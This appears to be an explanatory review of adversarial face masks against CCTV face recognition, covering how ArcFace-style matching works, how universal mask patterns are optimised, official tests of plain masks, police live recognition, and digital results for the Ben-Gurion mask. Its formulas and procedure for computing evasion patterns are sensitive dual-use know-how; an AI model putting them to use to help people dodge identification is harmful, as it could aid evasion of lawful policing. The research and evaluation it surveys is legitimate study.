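# Adversarial face masks against CCTV face recognition: what real-world tests show

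## How CCTV face recognition works and what a field test measures

Face recognition software matches a face in a picture to a stored photograph of a known person. Organisations use it to control access to buildings and devices and, with closed-circuit television (CCTV), to pick out particular people among those who pass a camera. An adversarial face mask is a cloth or paper mask printed with a pattern that a computer has calculated to make this matching fail. It is a type of adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that a neural network gives a wrong answer. Researchers first described adversarial images for modern neural networks in 2013.

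Most research uses digital tests, in which software edits the pattern into existing photographs. Physical tests, which put a real object in front of a real camera, are rarer. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) covers 40 papers on physical attacks from 2016 to 2024, which used masks, hats, glasses, stickers, make-up and projected light. Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021) ran one of the few physical tests with a CCTV setting. In *Adversarial Mask*, they tried a mask from Ben-Gurion University on thirty people in a corridor.

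### From camera to name

Suppose a man walks towards a network camera, and a computer stores photographs of a hundred people on a watchlist. Zolfi and colleagues divide the recognition process into five steps: record, detect, align, embed and verify.

A face detector searches each frame the camera records and cuts out every face it finds. If it finds none, the later steps cannot run. Alignment software then turns and scales the cut-out so that the features fall in standard places. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), the work behind the model in the corridor test, uses five facial points for this (the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth) and produces an image of 112 × 112 pixels. A face mask hides three of the five points, so the software has to estimate where they are.

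The aligned square goes into the face recognition model, a neural network that turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding, which has 512 entries in ArcFace. The system then compares this embedding with the stored ones, and the person whose stored embedding is most similar becomes the candidate. The system confirms the name only if the similarity exceeds a preset verification threshold, and otherwise the man stays unknown.

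The network need not have been trained on photographs of the hundred people. During training, ArcFace sorts photographs of many thousands of people by identity. The training rule pulls each person's embeddings towards a common direction and keeps a gap between neighbouring people. Deng and colleagues then discard the sorting layer and keep only the part that produces embeddings. They also scale all embeddings to the same length, so that they differ only in direction. The embeddings of two pictures of the same person should point in nearly the same direction, unlike those of two different people.

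Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, on a scale from -1 to 1. Suppose each embedding has only three numbers, with Anna's stored as (2, 1, 2) and a new frame of her giving (1, 2, 2). Multiplying the entries pairwise and adding gives 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Each embedding has length 3, the square root of 4 + 1 + 4, so the similarity is 8 / (3 × 3), or 0.89. This is above the threshold of 0.38 used in the corridor test, so the system identifies her. If Anna then puts on a patterned mask and the frame gives (-2, 1, 2), the sum is -4 + 1 + 4 = 1. The similarity drops to 0.11, which is below the threshold, so the system doesn't recognize her.

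The operator chooses the threshold, and that choice affects how well a mask appears to work. Zolfi and colleagues arrived at 0.38 by fixing the false acceptance rate, the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts, at 1%. At that rate, a stranger compared with a hundred stored people will, on average, be wrongly matched with one of them. An operator can raise the threshold to reduce false matches, but the system will then miss more of the people on the list, and each of those misses would count in the mask's favour.

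### Why a pattern can move an embedding

A neural network is a chain of multiplications and additions, and its output changes smoothly with its input. Anyone who has the network can therefore calculate whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would lower the similarity to the stored embedding. The attacker changes every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the similarity, recalculates, and repeats this hundreds of times.

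Researchers still disagree about why such steps add up to so large an effect, according to *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, a 2023 survey by Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues. One explanation is that an image has thousands of pixels, and tiny changes to each, all in the harmful direction, add up to a large one. In the survey's illustration, changing every pixel by 0.5 up or down raises a simple classifier's probability for a class from 12% to 82%. Another explanation is that training data leave out many features that appear in later inputs, so the network's decision boundaries are poorly placed for those inputs.

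Very small pixel changes are useless to an attacker who has to print them, however. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues fooled a face recognition network on every digital attempt by changing the pixels of a face by 1.7 on average. Printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, about thirteen times the size of the change that had fooled the network. Physical attackers therefore use visible patterns. They confine the pattern to an object, in this study spectacle frames covering about 6.5% of the image, and change the colours there as much as necessary.

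A mask has a much larger area for a pattern, and it also covers half the face. Even a blank mask removes information that the network relies on, so a physical test needs ordinary masks for comparison to show how much of the effect comes from the pattern.

### Dodging, impersonation and what the attacker knows

Sharif and colleagues distinguished dodging attacks, in which the wearer tries not to be recognised as herself, from impersonation attacks, in which she tries to pass for a particular other person. Their networks chose among a fixed set of people, so a dodge succeeded when the software identified the wearer as someone else in the set. CCTV systems of the kind described above can also return "unknown", which is the natural goal for a mask wearer.

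When a system uses a similarity threshold, a person can pass for someone else and still be recognized as themselves. Suppose the list also contains Bella, with the stored embedding (-2, 2, 1). A frame of Anna with the embedding (0, 1, 1) has a similarity of 0.71 to both Bella and Anna, far above the threshold of 0.38. In *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that most images from earlier methods that succeeded as impersonations failed as dodges when the attacker had no access to the model. A success rate for impersonation therefore cannot stand in for a success rate for dodging, though papers on physical attacks often report only one of the two.

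The other big difference between tests is how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, she has the network itself, including all its internal values, and can calculate the pattern directly against it. In a black-box attack, she has at most the network's outputs. She usually calculates the pattern on a substitute network and hopes that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the model she cannot inspect. Zhou and colleagues explain the failed dodges by the two models' different decision boundaries, since an image that just crosses the substitute's boundary may not cross the target's. Guesmi and colleagues call these transfer attacks "grey-box". The black-box result is the relevant one for a CCTV system whose make and software the wearer does not know, because a white-box result shows what is possible against a known, published network.

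Patterns can also be personal or universal. A personal pattern is calculated from photographs of one wearer, so each new wearer needs a new calculation. A universal pattern should work for everybody, so a single design can be put on any number of masks. It is harder to find, and Wang and colleagues note that its success rate tends to be lower.

### Preparing a pattern for the camera

A pattern calculated for one photograph usually stops working once the head tilts or the light changes. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, proposed what has become the standard remedy, expectation over transformation. It optimises the pattern over a whole collection of simulated viewing conditions at once. For a dodging attack on face recognition the idea comes down to this:

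$$\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\cos\big(f(t(x,p)),\, e\big)\right]$$

Here *p* is the pattern, *x* is a photograph of the wearer, and *t* is one random set of conditions from the chosen collection *T*, such as a tilt, a change of brightness and some noise. *t(x, p)* is the photograph with the pattern on it under those conditions. The face recognition model *f* turns the result into an embedding, *e* is the stored embedding, and 𝔼 means the average. The solution is the pattern that gives the lowest average similarity between the two embeddings over all the conditions in *T*. Because no computer can try them all, the software draws a few at random, adjusts the pattern to lower the similarity under those, and repeats.

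Athalye and colleagues altered objects, not faces, to make a classifier give them a chosen wrong label. In simulation, the classifier gave that label to their flat images under 96.4% of random conditions and to their three-dimensional objects under 83.4%. They then printed a turtle and a baseball and photographed each 100 times. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and the baseball an espresso in 59.

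The method gives no guarantee for conditions outside *T*. A wider *T* generally requires a stronger and more visible pattern, because the pattern must survive more kinds of change. This matters for CCTV because the distance to the camera can vary widely. In the simulation used for the turtle, that distance varied only between 2.5 and 3.0 units, while a person who walks from twelve metres away to three changes it by a factor of four.

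A second ingredient is a penalty on abrupt changes of colour, known as total variation:

$$TV(p) = \sum_{r,c} \sqrt{B_{r,c}^2 + S_{r,c}^2}$$

For the pixel in row *r* and column *c*, *B* is the difference in colour from the pixel below and *S* the difference from the pixel to the right. The formula combines the two differences for each pixel, then adds up the results over the whole pattern. In a patch of even colour, each pixel contributes zero. A black pixel (0) next to two white ones (1) contributes √2, about 1.41, so a fine chequerboard scores very high and a slow gradient very low. The optimisation multiplies this score by a weight and adds it to the similarity it is trying to lower. Sharif and colleagues included the penalty because smooth patterns look more natural and because cameras are unlikely to capture extreme differences between adjacent pixels accurately, and detail that the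 camera loses cannot affect the network.

### What lies between the file and the film

Wang and colleagues describe a physical attack as going from virtual to real and back to virtual, with losses at both steps. The table follows a mask pattern through these steps. Its last column draws on a list of commonly simulated changes in an earlier survey, *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022).

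| Source of loss | What happens to the pattern | Common stand-in in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Printing colours | The printer cannot produce some colours and shifts others | None in the list; a separate penalty discourages unprintable colours |
| Fabric | Cloth holds ink differently from paper, and its weave blurs edges | None |
| Fit | The mask sits too high, too low or askew, and bends round the nose | Small shifts and distortions |
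| Pose | The head turns, and part of the pattern goes out of view | Distortion, rotation by up to 15°, cropping |
| Light | Shadows and lamps change brightness and contrast | Brightness and contrast changes |
| Blur | A walking person smears across the exposure | None |
| Sensor noise | The camera adds random speckle, more of it in dim light | Random noise |
| Compression | The camera discards fine detail to save bandwidth | None |
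| Resizing | Software scales the face to the network's input size | Scaling from 0.25 to 1.25 times |

Several of the empty entries are typical of CCTV, where people move, light is often poor and the video reaches the computer in compressed form. Random noise may cover part of the gap. Some researchers also photograph printed patterns, pair each photograph with its digital original, and use the pairs to train software to model how printing and filming change a pattern. Individual studies add their own simulations too. Still, results from a simulation that leaves out blur and compression are weak evidence of how a pattern will perform under either.

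Test set-ups differ most in movement. The 2022 survey separates stationary tests, in which both object and camera keep still, from dynamic ones, and lists all eleven of its physical attacks on face recognition as stationary. One of the eleven is the Ben-Gurion mask, whose wearers actually walked along a corridor, so the survey's classification should be read with some caution. Even so, the other ten "physical" results may come from people posing in front of a camera.

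### Four measures that do not convert into each other

Average similarity is the mean cosine similarity between the stored embedding and the embeddings from the test frames. It needs no threshold, so it is convenient for comparing several masks on one network. But if the threshold is 0.38, a mean of 0.30 can still include many frames in which the system identifies the wearer. Averages from different networks also can't be compared directly, because each network has its own threshold for the same false acceptance rate.

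The recognition rate depends on the threshold. Zolfi and colleagues define the rate as the number of frames in which the system recognised the person correctly, divided by the number in which it detected a face. This excludes frames without a detected face. If a detector finds a face in only 10 of 100 frames and the network recognises 8 of those, the recognition rate is 80%, although the system identified the person in only 8 of the 100 frames.

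Persistence detection measures whether the system would have raised an alarm. It counts a person as identified only if enough frames within a sliding window match, for example 7 out of 10, which guards against a single false match. Suppose the camera films two people for 40 frames each and the system recognises each of them in 20, a recognition rate of 50%. If recognised and unrecognised frames alternate for the first person, no window of ten contains more than five matches, and the system never identifies her. If the second person's 20 matches come in one unbroken run, the system identifies him before the run is half over.

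The two measures also diverged in the corridor test. One of the comparison masks had a female face printed on it, and the system recognised its wearers in just 28% of frames. Under the 7-in-10 rule, it still identified at least 25 of the 30 people, so a system can have a low recognition rate and still catch most wearers. Systems may also combine frames in other ways. Deng and colleagues average the embeddings of all frames of a video into one before comparing, and neither measure can be used to predict how well a mask would work against that method.

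The attack success rate is the most common figure in the literature and the least consistently defined. Wang and colleagues define it as successful attacks divided by attempts, but an attempt can be an image, a video frame, a walk past the camera or a person. The definition also doesn't specify what counts as success. When a researcher in Sharif and colleagues' spectacle-frame study tried to pass for an actress, the network classified 87.87% of the images as her. When they counted only answers above a confidence threshold, the success rate for the same attack fell to 48.48%.

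Even figures with the same definition may be based on very different numbers of people. In *Ethical Testing in the Real World*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2020) reviewed seven papers on adversarial hats, clothing, patches and glasses. Six had between one and ten human subjects, and the number in the seventh was unknown. Four gave no information about age, sex or race. Many subjects were the researchers themselves or their colleagues. Hundreds of frames of one person do not make up for having few subjects, because the frames share a face, a skin tone and a way of wearing the item. If a system identifies none of three wearers, its identification rate for wearers in general could still be 63%, because a system with that rate would miss all three by chance about one time in twenty. If it identifies none of thirty, the corresponding rate is just under 10%.

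Albert and colleagues also insisted that digital results do not remove the need for a physical test, however varied the dataset. They stressed this because advocates had approached several of them about using such techniques in high-risk situations, where someone who trusts an unreliable pattern can come to harm.

### What a surveillance test should report

In a more recent survey, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) turn such complaints into a list of requirements. They argue that tests should cover the whole surveillance system over time, because success in single frames is too little evidence of how an attack affects that system. Evading detection in one frame doesn't help a person if the system detects her again in the next.

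They want tests to report how well an attack persists over time, across many frames. Tests should cover more than one camera and a range of distances, since physical performance is very sensitive to both. They should state the type of sensor, because a result from a colour camera may not hold for a system that also uses thermal images. The carrier, the object that bears the pattern, should be something a person could plausibly wear, because a large printed board and an ordinary-looking garment pose different threats even if they have the same success rate.

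Dela Cruz and colleagues arrange these demands in five successive stages. The first is digital tests on a single model, and the second is laboratory tests with a printed object at short range. The third introduces changes of distance and camera, the fourth requires success over many frames, and the fifth covers both combined visible and thermal sensing and patterns that the wearer can switch on. They find that most papers cover the early stages and far fewer cover all five.

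Their evidence comes from detecting and tracking whole people and from infrared cameras, not from face recognition. The requirement for persistence applies easily to face recognition, since a CCTV system that requires 7 matches in 10 frames also gathers evidence over time. The requirement for several cameras and distances applies too, because the image of the face goes through the same lens, compression and resizing before it reaches the network. Thermal imaging matters less where the system matches only visible-light photographs. The criteria also set no minimum numbers, so a paper could meet the third stage with two cameras or with twenty. None of the stages covers the number and variety of people who wear the pattern, which Albert and colleagues had found most lacking.

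## Official tests of ordinary face masks and of disguise detection

Even a mask with no adversarial pattern makes face recognition systems miss some matches, and the number missed varies greatly between systems. The largest tests are by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs software from companies and universities on its own collections of photographs.

### Masks drawn onto photographs

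In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) tested 89 algorithms that developers had submitted before mid-March 2020 without expecting NIST to test them on masks. The stored pictures were about a million office portraits of people applying for immigration benefits. The new pictures were 5.2 million webcam photographs from US border crossings, where staff pointed the camera at a cooperating traveller. The eyes in these photographs were 38 pixels apart on average, some heads were tilted, and a bright background sometimes left the face dark.

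Software located the facial features in each border photograph and painted a solid-coloured digital mask over the lower face. Ngan and colleagues varied the mask's shape (as wide as the face, or rounder like an N95 respirator), colour (light blue or black) and height. The lowest masks left the nose uncovered, the middle ones covered it in the usual way, and the highest reached almost to the eyes. The stored portraits had no masks, as is normally the case on a watchlist.

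Each algorithm then had to decide whether two pictures showed the same person. Ngan and colleagues set its threshold so that, without masks, it wrongly accepted one in 100,000 comparisons between different people. The miss rate, which NIST calls the false non-match rate, is the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that score below the threshold. The false acceptance rate here was a thousand times lower than the 1% in the corridor test, and the stricter threshold alone raises the miss rate.

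NIST also counts it as a miss when the software finds no face. The recognition rate in the corridor test excludes frames where no face was found, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

The table gives the miss rates of four of the 89 algorithms. The masks are wide in every column except the one for round masks.

| Developer | No mask | Blue, below nose | Blue, over nose | Blue, near eyes | Round blue, over nose | Black, over nose |
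|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepglint | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 4.6% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Chinese University of Hong Kong | 0.4% | 1.4% | 5.7% | 9.6% | 3.3% | 6.5% |
| Neurotechnology | 1.0% | 7.9% | 34.5% | 44.6% | 18.3% | 48.9% |
| Idemia | 1.1% | 20.5% | 64.7% | 69.7% | 43.9% | 74.0% |

The first and last rows differ by less than one percentage point without masks, but by 62 points with an ordinary blue mask over the nose. Idemia's algorithm ranked near the middle on uncovered faces, at 44th of the 89. For the median algorithm, the three mask heights multiplied the miss rate by about 10, 25 and 36. The best algorithms still missed only about 5% of people in the highest masks, which hid about 70% of the face.

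This greatly affects how to interpret a test of adversarial masks. Suppose a patterned mask stops recognition in 95% of trials. The pattern accounts for nearly all of that effect if a plain mask of the same shape stops recognition in 2.4% of trials, but for only about 30 points if the plain mask stops it in 64.7%. The plain and patterned masks therefore have to be tested on the same software.

Colour makes this comparison harder. Most algorithms did worse with black masks than with light blue ones, and Ngan and colleagues did not know why. For Neurotechnology's algorithm, changing the colour raised the miss rate by 14 percentage points. A plain blue control mask, like one of those in the corridor test, could therefore make a dark pattern look more effective than it is. Wide masks also generally produced about twice as many misses as round ones, so differences in shape can have a similar effect.

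Masks usually reduced false acceptances, in which the software mistakes one person for another, but by less than half. The software is thus more likely to label a person in a plain mask "unknown" than to identify them as somebody else.

A traveller whom the software rejects can normally try again with a better pose or better light, but Ngan and colleagues warn that a second attempt may fail for the same reason if the algorithm handles masks poorly. The many frames a CCTV camera captures as a person walks by also help less when the mask appears in every one.

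### After developers expected masks

By the autumn NIST had results for 65 newer algorithms. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) reports that their median miss rate on masked faces was about 25% lower than the earlier group's. Some developers had cut their miss rates to a tenth of what they had been. The best algorithms missed between 2.4% and 5% of masked people, against 0.3% to 0.5% without masks. Their performance on masked faces roughly matched that of the best software on uncovered faces in mid-2017. But some algorithms that did very well without masks still missed 10% to 40% of masked people.

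The November tests also put masks on both pictures, as might happen if an airport compared a picture of a masked passenger at check-in with a later one. Many algorithms then missed fewer people, but most produced 10 to 100 times as many false acceptances. Storing masked photographs of wanted people is therefore not an easy way to help a watchlist system recognise them in masks. Two newer algorithms, from Idemia and Pensees, kept their false acceptances about constant across every combination of masked and unmasked pictures.

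Ngan and colleagues outlined one such system. The software first checks whether the person is wearing a mask. If so, it compares only the region around the eyes; otherwise it compares the whole face. This should make an adversarial mask less effective, because most of the printed pattern would lie outside the area the recognition model uses. But the software would first have to recognise a brightly patterned object as a mask, and NIST's tests don't show whether it would, because they used plain masks.

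The newest results for masked faces date from December 2023 and come from a company that took part in the test. According to Neurotechnology's *FRTE Face Masks Effects* (2023), the best of 263 submissions missed 0.60% of people with digital masks and 0.13% of people without. Neurotechnology's own algorithm missed 0.75% of the masked faces, whereas its 2020 predecessor missed 34.5% of faces in wide blue masks that covered the nose. The two tests did not use exactly the same mix of masks. The company also gives the false acceptance rate as one in a million, which would be stricter than in 2020, but its pages are inconsistent on this point. The improvement is far too large to be explained by these differences.

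NIST seems to have shifted its focus away from masks since then. Its programme page, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, last updated in March 2025, still presents the November 2020 report as its publication on masks. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026), which describes results from October 2026, lists six one-to-one tests, none of which involves masks.

One of those six, which uses photographs from unattended kiosks, is relevant to CCTV. Many people in the photographs look down, and the camera cuts off part of some faces. At a false acceptance rate of one in 100,000, the best algorithm missed 3.34% of these people and the median one missed 13.17%. The best software in 2026 failed more often on uncovered faces at a kiosk than the best software of 2023 had on digitally masked faces at a staffed border desk. For good modern software, a poor picture can therefore cause more misses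 than a plain mask, and a camera on a corridor ceiling is likely to take poor pictures.

### People in real masks

A mask painted onto an existing photo always fits the face and can't affect the camera's exposure. Ngan and colleagues expected real masks to vary in fit and to affect exposure. Many cameras adjust their exposure automatically, so a dark mask can make the camera brighten the whole picture until the skin around the eyes is washed out. A white mask can make the camera darken the picture, leaving that skin too dark.

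The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran the corresponding test with real people at its Biometric Technology Rally, a yearly trial in Maryland that imitates identity checks on travellers. Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DHS finds facial recognition tech in COVID-19 mask wearers up to 96%* (2021) reports that 582 volunteers from 60 countries took part in autumn 2020, with and without masks of many kinds. DHS tested 60 combinations of six camera systems and ten matching algorithms. The median combination identified 93% of people without masks and 77% with them, while the best identified about 100% and 96%.

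The best systems performed similarly on real and digital masks, missing 4% of people at the rally and 2.4% to 5% in NIST's November tests. Mid-ranked systems did worse at the rally even on bare faces. The rally's median configuration missed 7% of people without masks, while an algorithm in the middle of NIST's first ranking missed about 1%. The rally's results included failures that occurred while taking the photographs, whereas NIST used existing photographs.

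Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains* (2022) reports that in the following year's rally, with 601 volunteers and 50 configurations, three quarters of the errors arose while the cameras were capturing the face and the rest during matching. Each check had to take less than five seconds, with no staff operating the equipment. On average, the systems identified 95% of people without masks and 86% of people with them. The rise from 77% to 86% for masked people is encouraging but not exact, because 77% was the median system's result and 86% is an average.

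Skin colour also affected the results. In 2020 the best systems identified everyone without a mask in every racial group, but with masks none of the 60 systems reached 95% for Black volunteers, according to Biometric Update's *DHS finds masks cause jump in face biometrics errors for some races* (2021). Yevgeniy Sirotin, the test site's technical director, said that errors arose in both capturing and matching darker-skinned faces, and that a mask upsets the contrast around the face, especially a bright white mask on dark skin. This is another reason to test adversarial masks on a varied group of wearers, since a pale pattern might defeat a camera through contrast alone on one face but not on another.

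All these people were cooperating: the rally's volunteers wanted the machine to identify them, and NIST's travellers were mostly looking into the camera. Academic work had the same emphasis. For *The Effect of Wearing a Mask on Face Recognition Performance*, Damer, Grebe and colleagues (2020) collected their own photographs of mask wearers to imitate uses such as border gates and logging in to a device. Passers-by have no reason to look up at a CCTV lens, so the DHS and NIST figures are best read as a lower limit on how much accuracy a CCTV system running the same software would lose when people wear plain masks.

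### Live recognition by the police

Police cameras are closer to that situation. In live facial recognition, software compares every face in a video feed with a watchlist and alerts officers when it finds a match. Britain's measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory (2023), evaluated the technology for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police, which use software from the Japanese company NEC. According to the official summary *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*, the laboratory later applied the same method and dataset to Corsight's Apollo 4, which Essex Police use.

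The main results of such a test are the hit rate, which is the share of people on the watchlist whom the system correctly identifies as they pass, and the false alert rate, which is the share of people not on the list who trigger an alert. For Apollo 4, Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports a hit rate of 89% and a false alert rate of 0.017%, or about one false alert for every 5,900 people. At that hit rate, roughly one in nine people on the watchlist would pass without triggering an alert, even if they wore no special mask.

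The laboratory examined thresholds of 55, 60 and 65 and found no statistically significant bias at any of them, according to Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026). These numbers are on Corsight's own scale and can't be compared with the cosine similarity of 0.38 in the corridor test. A threshold for one police system can't be applied to another either. Essex Police had said they would set their threshold at "0.6 or above", but Biometric Update points out that this figure came from tests of NEC's software, not of the product Essex uses.

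The length of the watchlist matters too, because every stored face is another chance of a false match. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that police scanned more than 500,000 faces in a recent trial on London's railways and had one false match. At the laboratory rate of 0.017%, there would have been about 85. A shorter watchlist, a stricter threshold or different software could each explain the difference.

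The trial led directly to no arrests, but its hit rate can't be calculated from that without knowing how many people on the list walked past. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, or 99.5%. Officers can therefore usually trust an alert, but this figure isn't a hit rate either, because it leaves out wanted people whose masks defeat the software and who therefore trigger no alert.

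The National Physical Laboratory designed its evaluation's method and dataset to reveal any effect of ethnicity, age and gender, so the 89% figure doesn't show how often the system would find somebody in a mask. Essex Police note that surroundings affected how well the software identified people, both in this evaluation and in a separate Cambridge study that had led the force to pause its deployment. A plain mask would add to any loss of accuracy caused by the surroundings.

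### Disguise as a concealment attack

Testers of biometric systems treat deliberate disguise separately from ordinary face covering. They class it as a presentation attack, in which someone presents an object or an altered face to the sensor in order to interfere with the system. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to test software that detects such attacks. In its terms, someone who impersonates another person is an impostor and someone who dodges recognition is a concealer, so a person who wears an adversarial mask against CCTV is a concealer.

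The standard measures a detector by the share of attacks it accepts as normal and the share of normal presentations it flags as attacks. Testers report the first share separately for each type of attack object. If a detector catches all of 100 silicone masks and none of 100 printed photographs, an overall rate of 50% would hide the fact that a printed photograph is enough to get past it. For the same reason, a good result on silicone masks is no evidence that the detector would catch a cloth mask with a computed pattern.

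The second error, the false alarm, is the more troublesome one for face masks. Suppose 10,000 people pass a camera, 1,000 of them in ordinary masks and one in an adversarial mask. A detector that flags every covered face catches the attacker but also raises 1,000 false alarms. To be useful, it would have to distinguish the computed pattern on an adversarial mask from the flowers, logos and football colours on ordinary ones. Staff at a passport gate can ask a person to take the mask off, but nobody is there to ask at an unattended corridor camera.

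Since 2023 NIST has tested software of this kind in a programme separate from its recognition tests. The software checks whether something is wrong with a picture, without trying to identify the person. In Biometric Update's *NIST unmasks results of presentation attack detection and image defect software testing*, Mei Ngan, who also led the mask studies, gives the example of an image of a mask that resembles another person's face. That kind of disguise is meant to pass for a real face, whereas a printed cloth mask is plainly visible and works, if at all, by shifting the embedding.

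NIST, DHS and the National Physical Laboratory appear to have published no result for an adversarially computed mask. At NIST, Ngan and colleagues acknowledged that the plain colours they tested could not represent masks "advertised to thwart face recognition" or masks with logos, text or patterns. They thought patterned masks might make software misjudge where the facial features are, which would misalign the face before it reached the recognition model.

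## How a universal mask pattern is computed, and its results on digital images

The evidence on computed patterns comes from academic research. The mask that Zolfi and colleagues later tested in the corridor started as a white rectangle of 60 × 112 pixels. Software placed it on photographs of a hundred people, compared the masked faces with the stored embeddings, and recoloured the pixels step by step to lower the similarity. The researchers then measured its effect on photographs of people who were not among the hundred.

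### From a flat rectangle to a masked face

Zolfi and colleagues reconstruct each face in three dimensions before adding the mask, so that the pattern curves round the nose and cheeks and changes shape in the picture when the head turns, as a worn mask would. Their software finds landmark points on the face, which determine where each pixel of the mask goes. It then passes the photograph to a network described in *Joint 3D Face Reconstruction and Dense Alignment with Position Map Regression Network* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2018).

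This network produces a flattened map of the face, including parts the camera can't see. Each of the map's 256 × 256 pixels stores a point's horizontal position, vertical position and depth, instead of the three colour values in an ordinary image. The same pixel always stands for the same part of the face, such as the tip of the nose, whatever the person or pose. Feng and colleagues trained the network on more than 60,000 images and gave the most weight to errors at 68 key points, such as those around the eyes and mouth.

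Zolfi and colleagues transfer both the photograph and the mask to this flat map, randomly alter the mask, combine the two, and convert the result back into an ordinary picture, so the mask follows the shape of the face whichever way the head is turned.

Zolfi and colleagues' rendering partly follows *FaceX-Zoo*, a face recognition toolbox by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), who drew masks onto photographs to train networks to cope with masks. Their ordinary network ranked the right person first for 27.03% of digitally masked faces. After training that included masked pictures, it did so for 78.39%. The same software drew the masks for training and testing, so the gain with real masks could be smaller. Still, the gain is large, and none of the networks that Zolfi and colleagues attacked had been designed for masked faces.

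The random alterations, which apply expectation over transformation, include small shifts and rotations of the mask, changes in contrast and brightness, and added noise. Zolfi and colleagues left out the simulated folds that other researchers use for T-shirts, because a mask keeps its shape on the face. They also didn't simulate video compression, and their software doesn't match the mask's shading to the light in the photograph. *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* (2020) describes a renderer that does this by estimating the lighting on the face and applying it to whatever has been added.

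### What the calculation minimises

In slightly simplified notation, Zolfi and colleagues look for the mask *M* that solves this problem:

$$\min_{M}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\theta}\left[\frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j \in J}\frac{\cos\big(f_j(R_\theta(M,x)),\,e_j\big)+1}{2}\right] + \lambda\, TV(M)$$

Here *x* is a photograph of one person, θ is one random set of alterations, and *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*M*, *x*) is the picture of that person wearing the altered mask. *J* is the set of face recognition models used in the calculation. Model *f*<sub>j</sub> turns the picture into an embedding, and *e*<sub>j</sub> is the person's stored embedding from the same model. Adding 1 and dividing by 2 rescales the cosine similarity from between -1 and 1 to between 0 and 1. *TV* is the total variation penalty on abrupt colour changes, also between 0 and 1, and its weight λ is 0.1.

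Averaging over photographs of different people makes the pattern universal, because a colour that lowers the similarity for one person but raises it for most others won't be kept. Averaging over θ likewise favours colours that work across different positions and lighting. Averaging over models is optional, but it should help the pattern transfer to other networks, because a pattern that works on several networks can't depend on the peculiarities of one.

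The smoothness term has little influence compared with the similarity term. When the mean similarity falls from 0.7 to 0.1, the first part of the formula falls by 0.30, from 0.85 to 0.55. Even the roughest possible pattern adds a penalty of only 0.1, which a fall of 0.2 in similarity offsets. The formula has no penalty for colours that a printer can't produce. It also has no verification threshold, so Zolfi and colleagues push the similarity as low as they can.

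In each round, the software puts the current mask on a random batch of photographs and adjusts the mask's pixels to improve the score. It finds these adjustments by working backwards through both the recognition network and the rendering. This works only because every rendering step is differentiable, meaning that a small change in the mask changes the finished picture by a calculable amount. The small training set had five photographs each of 50 men and 50 women from CASIA-WebFace, a public collection of face photographs.

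Later designs compute the pattern in much the same way but change how the mask looks. VIPL (2025), a Chinese computer vision laboratory, reports a method called NatMask that also uses three-dimensional reconstruction and differentiable rendering but aims for masks that look normal. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to hide identity in images, lists the Zolfi mask and a 2023 successor that hides its pattern in a decorative style.

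### Two ways to build the stored embedding

How much a mask lowers the similarity also depends on the stored embedding used for comparison. Zolfi and colleagues tested two kinds on a hundred people from CASIA-WebFace, using five unmasked photographs of each person. The first kind was the average over those five photographs. The second also included a copy of each photograph with a digital blue, black or white mask added, so it was an average over ten. The table gives the mean similarity between these stored embeddings and other pictures of the same people.

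| Stored embedding built from | No mask | Blue mask | Black mask | White mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare photographs only | 0.732 | 0.399 | 0.407 | 0.428 |
| Bare and masked photographs | 0.682 | 0.547 | 0.549 | 0.561 |

Adding masked copies to the pictures averaged into a stored embedding lowers its similarity to bare faces by 0.05 and raises its similarity to masked ones by 0.13 to 0.15. A stored embedding that includes the effect of a mask lies closer to any new picture of the person in a mask. For example, if a bare photograph has the embedding (1, 0) and a masked one has (0, 1), their similarity is zero, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), has a similarity of 0.71 to both.

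Mixed embeddings make the attacker's job harder. With bare stored photographs, a plain blue mask alone lowers the mean to 0.399, so a computed pattern has to lower it by only about 0.02 more to reach the corridor threshold of 0.38. With the mixed version, the blue mask leaves the mean 0.17 above the threshold. Zolfi and colleagues calculated their pattern against the bare embeddings but tested it against the mixed ones, which was the less favourable comparison for them.

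Against an ordinary watchlist of photographs of unmasked faces, the patterned mask would probably evade recognition at least as well as in these tests, but so would a plain mask, and the pattern would account for less of the effect. The table doesn't show whether mixed embeddings are worth adopting, because it contains no comparisons between different people. In NIST's November tests, false acceptances had increased greatly for most algorithms when both pictures showed masked faces.

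### Results on people outside the calculation

For the main digital test, Zolfi and colleagues used about 20,000 photographs of 200 other people from CASIA-WebFace, half of them women. They attacked the same 100-layer version of ArcFace that they had used to compute the pattern. The mean similarity fell from about 0.7 without a mask to about 0.1 with the patterned mask.

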